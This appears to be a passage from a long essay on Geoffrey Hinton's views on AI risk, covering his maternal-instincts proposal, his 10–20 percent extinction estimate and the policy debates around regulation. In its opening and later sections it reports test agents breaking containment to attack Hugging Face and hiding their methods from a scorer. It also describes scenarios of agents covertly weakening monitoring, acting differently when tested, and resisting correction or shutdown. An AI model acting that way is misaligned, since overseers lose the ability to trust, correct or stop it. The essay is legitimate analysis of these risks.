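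It is much weaker evidence of a wish for power. The agents wanted access to Hugging Face mainly because it might help them pass a test. Agents with a more general wish for power would collect access before they had any use for it, or keep it after their tasks ended. The agents also didn't always try to survive. Cotra (2026) reports in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that several agents volunteered for experiments that ended their own runs early, so that others could learn from the result. Hinton's argument allows an agent to sacrifice itself for its own goal, but it doesn't predict that an agent would risk failing its own task to help others with theirs.

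Cotra nevertheless finds the incident more alarming than Hinton's account suggests. She thinks it was more than halfway from the reward hacking of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She fears that a group of agents could keep running secretly inside an AI company, weaken its monitoring, and draw in newer models as the company hands over more of its work. None of those agents would have to value power for its own sake. The incident also shows that an AI may not need to talk people out of using an off switch, because they may not know in time that they should use it. OpenAI learned of the break-in about a week after it happened.

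### The mother and the baby

The only model Hinton knows of for a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. He based a proposal on it in August 2025 at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas. He said that companies were wrong to think they could keep AI submissive, because much smarter systems would find ways around any restriction. Egan reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* that he suggested building "maternal instincts" into AI instead, so that it would keep caring about people after it became more powerful than they are.

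He explained the idea more fully in December, in TMTPost's *Maternal Instincts are Key to AI's Co-existence With Humans* (2025). A mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying, and her hormones reward her for being kind to it. Evolution shaped these responses extensively, and Hinton wants engineers to do the equivalent for AI. He expects the heads of technology companies to dislike the plan because it puts them in the baby's position.

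An AI that could rewrite its own code could presumably delete its concern for people, but Hinton thinks it wouldn't want to. He says most mothers would refuse an offer to turn off their maternal instincts so that crying no longer bothered them, because they would realise it was bad for the baby. If one AI mother did turn against people, he hopes the others would restrain it.

The reply about rewriting code is stronger than it may sound, and it rests on the same reasoning as the warning. Bostrom had listed keeping one's present goals among the subgoals that nearly any agent would have, since an agent that changes its goals is unlikely to achieve the old ones. An AI that cared about people would therefore resist losing that concern. It would resist correction just as firmly if the concern were slightly wrong, for example if it wanted people to be safe but cared little whether they were free.

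A baby also has only limited control over its mother. It can get her to feed it by crying, but it can't stop her from moving to another country. She decides what is good for it, and overrules it many times a day. If Hinton's plan worked, people would be safe and well looked after but still unable to correct or stop the AI, so the plan would help them survive the loss of control rather than prevent it.

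### What a method would need

Hinton said at Ai4 that it wasn't clear to him how to build such instincts technically. Engineers can't write "care about people" into a neural network, because they don't choose its weights. They can only choose what it learns from and which behaviour they reward. Hinton told One Decision that this gives them about as much control as parents have over a child, and that the most important thing parents do is set a good example. Current chatbots learn from everything their makers can find on the web, including the diaries of serial killers. Training AI on better examples is the closest he comes to proposing a method.

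Training an AI to care about people leaves two large problems. First, training can teach a broader lesson than anyone intended. In the August 2026 interview, Hinton said that a chatbot trained to give wrong answers might conclude that lying is acceptable in general. Second, it is hard to check whether the training worked, because a system that only pretended to care would also behave kindly while people were rewarding it. In one of Anthropic's experiments, Claude misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test than when it stated that the situation was real. Passing a test of maternal instincts would therefore be weak evidence that a system cares. Evolution also had millions of years to produce maternal instincts, and many mothers could fail without ending the process.

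LeCun replied on LinkedIn that Hinton was proposing a simplified version of LeCun's own long-standing plan. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital* quotes LeCun as wanting to "hardwire the architecture" so that an AI can act only to complete the objectives people give it, within guardrails. The main guardrails would be empathy and submission to humans. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* adds his examples of simpler guardrails, such as a rule against running people over. LeCun sees these built-in rules as the machine equivalent of instincts.

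The two plans are less alike than LeCun suggests, because he wants the machine to submit and Hinton thinks submission will fail. LeCun's plan has the advantage of specifying where the instincts would go. In his design, one fixed part of the system scores how good or bad each situation is. That part could, for example, give a good score when the system perceives joy in nearby people. This would be a start on empathy, but a system could also get a good score by making people look joyful or by drugging them. A critique of the design is titled *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, and the same could be said of Hinton's proposal. Neither man has explained how to specify care so that a very clever system can't satisfy the description without doing what was intended.

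Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and longtime friend of Hinton's, rejects his aim of giving AI maternal instincts. She told CNN that this was "the wrong way to frame it" and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Hinton's plan does have the drawback she identifies, since babies don't run their own lives. But her objection leaves open how people would keep their agency alongside something much smarter than they are. At Ai4 a year later, she criticised "doomerism" about AI and described AI as a powerful tool that could do harm in the wrong hands. If AI remains a tool, people don't need it to have maternal instincts, but Hinton argues that agents with subgoals will not remain tools.

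Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", took a position closer to Hinton's at the same conference. In Egan's *Godfather of AI*, he says that the agents that had recently broken out of their tests were amoral rather than evil, and that developers should make AI care about humanity. He also says the agents "didn't know they're cheating". That is hard to believe of the agents at Hugging Face, which went to great lengths to hide from a scorer how they had got their answers. If they did know, developers will have to make an AI care about the difference between right and wrong as well as teach it the difference.

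Hinton told reporters there that people might still be able to make AI benevolent "because we're still in control". This was more hopeful than his earlier warnings, which offered no way for people to live safely with something smarter than them. In December 2025 he had told TMTPost that he was "quite hopeful", although he had held the view for only a few months and hadn't read all the literature. That same month, he told Zhao that there might not be enough time to work out how to coexist with superintelligence.

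By October 2026, Hinton sounded less sure. According to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026), he asked that month whether developers could give AI a concern for people that would last once it could change its own code, a question he had answered confidently ten months earlier. At the same event, he told the *Telegraph* that if we don't make AI care about us, "we're toast". Hinton has become more hopeful that a solution exists, but he has shown little sign of expecting anyone to find it in time.

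## How Hinton rates the risk of extinction and what he asks of governments

Hinton usually says there is a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity. The figure has come up on the floor of the US Senate, according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026). His estimate is a compromise between his own opinion and other people's. Most of what he asks of governments would make sense even if the risk were much lower.

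### Where the figure comes from

Hinton called extinction "not inconceivable" in March 2023 and later put the chance at about 10 percent. Asked on BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme in December 2024 whether he had changed his mind, he answered, "Not really, 10 to 20." News reports gave the period as the next thirty years. His reason was that people had never had to deal with anything more intelligent than themselves, which was also true when he put the chance at 10 percent.

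Six months before the BBC interview, he told the evaluation group METR that he actually thought the risk was above 50 percent. He didn't usually say so because other people thought it was lower. Once he took everyone's opinion into account, he found 10 to 20 percent plausible.

As an invented example of how this could work, suppose Hinton's own estimate is 50 percent and three colleagues he respects say 10, 4 and 1 percent. The average of the four estimates is about 16 percent. Hinton may weigh other people's opinions quite differently.

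It is sensible to give some weight to well-informed people who disagree with you, but doing so makes the published figure easy to misuse. Hinton's 16 percent already takes account of three colleagues' estimates. If a journalist averaged it with those same estimates, the colleagues' doubts would count twice and the result would be about 8 percent. The higher figure, Hinton's estimate before he adjusts for their views, is a better measure of how convincing he finds his own argument.

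He also uses the same range for two different events. On the BBC he was talking about extinction, but in the spring of 2025 he told CBS there was a 10 to 20 percent risk that AI would take control from humans (FOX 32 Chicago, *'Godfather of AI' issues 'dire' warning about future of humanity*, 2025). Hinton doesn't believe that every takeover would kill everyone, since his maternal instincts proposal depends on a powerful AI looking after people. If the chance of takeover were 20 percent and half of all takeovers ended in extinction, the chance of extinction would be 10 percent.

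By September 2026, Hinton was giving a less precise estimate. He told ABC Radio in Australia that experts were going by instinct, and he put the risk somewhere well above 1 percent and well below 99 percent (Wood, 2026, *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*).

### Jensen Huang and the bus

Nine days after that report, the *New York Times* published a podcast interview with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, whose chips power much of the AI industry. Huang said that the 10 to 20 percent figure was "not grounded on science" and that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. In reply, Hinton told the *Guardian* in October that he was only pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would get on a bus if they heard it had a 10 percent chance of crashing (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*).

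Huang is right that Hinton's number isn't based on data. Engineers can estimate how often buses crash because many buses have crashed, but there are no past superintelligences to count. Hinton had admitted almost as much on ABC Radio. Without such data, Huang can't show that the risk is small either. His complaint about Hinton's predictions is fair when applied to the one about radiologists, but not to all of them.

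The bus comparison makes the choice look too easy. A passenger who waits for the next bus loses half an hour, whereas giving up advanced AI could mean giving up medical treatments that Hinton himself expects it to produce. How precisely people need to know the risk therefore depends on how much they would give up to avoid it. Even a 1 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million deaths on average, which is enough to justify independent testing and far more safety research. It is harder to say whether it would justify doing without the most capable AI for decades, and that decision depends a good deal on whether the true figure is 1 percent or 20.

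Constantin also reports Huang as saying that AI labs that lack control should not ship. Hinton and Huang disagree about how worried to be, but Hinton would be unlikely to object to that rule.

### From a one-sentence statement to a vetoed law

When Hinton left Google, he warned about AI but proposed no policy. AP's *Scientists warn of AI dangers but don't agree on solutions* quotes him as saying at MIT that week, "I'm not sure there is a solution." Later in 2023, in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, he said of AI, "I have no advice," and contrasted it with climate change, where people at least know that they must burn less carbon or remove it from the air.

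His early commitments were correspondingly vague. On 30 May 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement, published by the Center for AI Safety, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. *Hinton, Bengio, Altman sign letter warning of ‘risk of extinction’ from AI* (Hemmadi, 2023) reports more than 350 signatories, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among them. The statement contained no specific request, which probably made it easier for the company heads to sign.

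That autumn Hinton joined 23 other experts in asking for something a company could fail to do. They wanted AI labs to spend a third of their research and development budgets on safety and ethical use, as BetaKit's *Hinton, Bengio, among 24 expert signatories with policy-focused AI recommendations* reports. An expanded version appeared in *Science* in May 2024 as "Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress". It asked governments to:

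- set up well-funded, expert institutions that can act quickly;
- require rigorous risk assessments and make developers show that their systems are safe;
- fix rules in advance that take effect when AI reaches particular levels of ability;
- be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, and to halt it if necessary.

California's SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have put a modest part of this into law. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used a very large amount of computing power. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes such as mass deaths or $500 million of damage, and be able to shut down the copies they controlled. They would also have had to hire outside auditors, report safety incidents within 72 hours and protect whistleblowers. Hinton, Yoshua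 Bengio and two other professors called the bill the bare minimum for effective regulation.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Fei-Fei Li opposed it. Some opponents said that the state should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than the models themselves, or that the federal government should write the rules. Others worried that companies and researchers who publish a model's weights could be sued over uses they can't control. Hinton has little sympathy with that last worry. He opposes releasing the weights of the strongest models, because anyone can then retrain them for harmful purposes and nobody can take them back.

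Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that it singled out expensive models even when people used them for harmless things, and ignored smaller ones that could be just as dangerous. This objection is reasonable if the worry is a bad decision in a hospital or a power station. It is weaker if the worry is takeover, because Hinton expects that from the most capable systems, which usually cost the most to train. Distillation can put much of the same ability into a cheaper model, but only after somebody has built the expensive one. A year later Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

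### Whether he changed his mind about stopping

In the spring of 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Hinton did not sign it, and told CNN that if people in America stopped, people in China wouldn't. In the WNYC interview he said that no single nation could stop AI because nations compete, and that even a powerful world government would probably fail because AI is so useful.

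On 22 October 2025 he signed the same institute's Superintelligence Statement, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Under the statement, governments should lift the prohibition only when scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be developed safely and controllably and the public strongly supports developing it. BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* reported more than 1,500 signatories. They included one current employee each from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

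Much of the apparent reversal comes from Hinton predicting in 2023 what governments would do and saying in 2025 what they should do. He had told WNYC that stopping might be sensible, just as people might have been better off without fossil fuels, but that it was "far too late". The 2025 statement is also narrower than a call to halt all AI development. The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reports that Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures, not a ban "in the usual sense".

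Russell's description is a bit too gentle. Companies would reach superintelligence by improving the general models they already sell, so a government that wanted to prohibit it would have to stop those improvements at some point, which the statement doesn't specify. The statement's first condition could also keep the prohibition in force for a very long time, because Hinton and LeCun disagree about whether controlling AI is hard. Competition between countries is still as much of an obstacle as it was in 2023.

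Hinton does not seem to think he has solved this. In October 2026, a year after he signed the statement, he again said that AI would not stop, because it is too useful and profitable and some companies and countries would carry on while others waited (虎嗅网). His signature is best read as an attempt to raise public pressure. Unlike in 2023, he now has advice to give.

### Washington in September 2026

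On 16 September 2026 Hinton spoke at a private briefing for US senators. Bernie Sanders, who has proposed a law to pause AI development, arranged it after the attack on Hugging Face and a public resignation from Anthropic. *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (Curi, 2026) lists the other speakers as Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the attack. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reports that no one from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak.

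As he left, Hinton said there was perhaps a year to set limits on AI, Fourlis (2026) reports in *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο*. He told the *Atlantic* that the senators had responded well to the comparison of AI with medicines. Tegmark made the same comparison and called for an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves drugs in the United States (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*).

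Hinton wants the makers of the most capable AI systems to follow the same process as drug companies, which must give a regulator evidence that a new medicine is safe and wait for its approval before selling it. Today AI companies usually release a model first and deal with problems when they appear, so the public bears the risk until then.

The comparison has a weakness, which is clear from Hinton's own remarks. In his October interview, he pointed out that a model stored in a file does nothing, and that the danger begins when a company runs it, for example to test it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test, so a regulator that looked at models only before release would have come too late to prevent the attack. Drug law addresses a similar problem by requiring permission before the first trial in people. The equivalent for AI would be to inspect a company's containment before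 it first runs a powerful new model.

Hinton has since supported something close to that. On 13 October he and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in an open letter asking for an international body on containment. According to Constantin, the body would set standards for containing models that can hack and would record containment failures. The letter is narrower than the Superintelligence Statement and much easier to act on, because no one can yet check whether a superintelligence would be safe, but an inspector can check whether a test system is connected to the internet.

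Hinton is less keen on a "kill switch". The day before the briefing, Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana tried to get a bill through the Senate without a vote that would force the largest AI companies to build one. Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, blocked it, saying Congress needed more facts and asking whether every search engine would need a switch too. Hinton told CNN that a kill switch would not work in the long run because he expects a superintelligence to talk people out of using it. His support for SB 1047, which also required a means of shutting models down, is consistent with this because a switch is useful while AI is too weak to get around it.

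Hinton told the *Atlantic* that regulation should be like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes. Ma reports that he doesn't want it to stop people from developing things or getting rich by doing so. Yet he has also backed a slowdown. That September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to improve AI more slowly, Hinton described the idea as sensible. Amodei wanted outside evaluators inside AI companies, limits agreed between companies in democratic countries, and eventually coordination with authoritarian governments. Hinton later gave the plan an A and Amodei's courage in proposing it an A+. He thought voluntary restraint was better than nothing but could not replace government-required independent testing. He has observed that companies like to say they support reasonable regulation until somebody proposes a specific rule.

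The steering-wheel image therefore leaves out part of what he wants, because a driver who can't see the road should also slow down. It is probably a better way to persuade senators than a call for prohibition, but it did not persuade them quickly. Hinton had come away only slightly more hopeful, since the senators who attended were the ones already worried about AI. On 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the November election.

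### Whether rival countries would cooperate

The most common argument against slowing down is that China would then reach superintelligence first. Hinton told Channel 4 News in November 2026 that he was glad Anthropic warned people about the dangers, but he was not convinced by its argument for pressing ahead so that China does not win. He asked whether it made more sense to work for a careful company in the hope that it got there first, or to "just try and slow everything down anyway". Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, describes him as firmly in favour of slowing down.

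Hinton's view of control supports this position. If nobody can control a superintelligence, it matters little which country builds it. Building it first is an advantage only if the winner is more likely to make it safe, and a race leaves less time for that.

Hinton expects countries to cooperate only on preventing an AI takeover, because a takeover would be bad for all of them. He often compares this to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to avoid a nuclear war that both would have lost. In Shanghai in July 2025, he proposed an international network of institutes that would study how to make AI benevolent. He thinks this research is largely separate from making AI more intelligent, so a country could share it without giving away its lead.

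Two governments may both prefer a slowdown and still race, because each fears that the other will cheat. Training runs are harder to detect than missiles, which each side could count from satellites during the Cold War. The governments may also disagree about how large the risk is, and one that puts it at 1 percent will accept fewer limits than one that puts it at 20 percent.

Scientists have made some progress on what an agreement might contain. At a 2024 meeting in Venice, which Hinton joined remotely, researchers from China, the United States and elsewhere proposed that each country register the AI systems within its borders. National authorities would then agree on red lines, such as an AI copying itself or deliberately deceiving its makers, according to a report republished by Portside. The researchers' governments had not agreed to any of these proposals.

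### Whether the warnings distract from present harms

Some critics think Hinton is drawing attention away from people AI is already hurting. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist Google forced out in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models, has argued that talk of extinction lets companies avoid questions about biased systems, badly paid workers and the use of other people's data. Hinton made this charge easier to believe in May 2023, when he told CNN that such concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own.

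Li makes a milder version of the complaint. She agrees that AI poses urgent risks but thinks that exaggerated talk of extinction is a bad basis for policy. In November 2026 Margaret Hoover, host of PBS's *Firing Line*, asked Hinton why Li was wrong. He answered that the public should trust experts who had given something up to warn people, rather than company owners who say there is nothing to worry about (凤凰网). This was a poor answer to Li, who does not dismiss the risks. He had given a better one earlier in the interview, when he said that politicians were right to work on discrimination and jobs but also had to start work on the risk of AI takeover.

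Focusing on future harms would be a distraction if it led governments to drop rules on present ones. In the United States, the bigger obstacle to addressing both has been opposition to regulating AI at all. Hinton has called President Trump's attempt to prevent any regulation "crazy", in The Daily Beast's *Godfather of AI Sounds Alarm on Trump's Crazy Tech Strategy*. Several of the measures he supports would also help with the harms Gebru describes. Independent evaluators can test a model for racial bias as well as for deception, and whistleblowers can report either. A prohibition on superintelligence, however, would not help people who are refused loans by biased programs.
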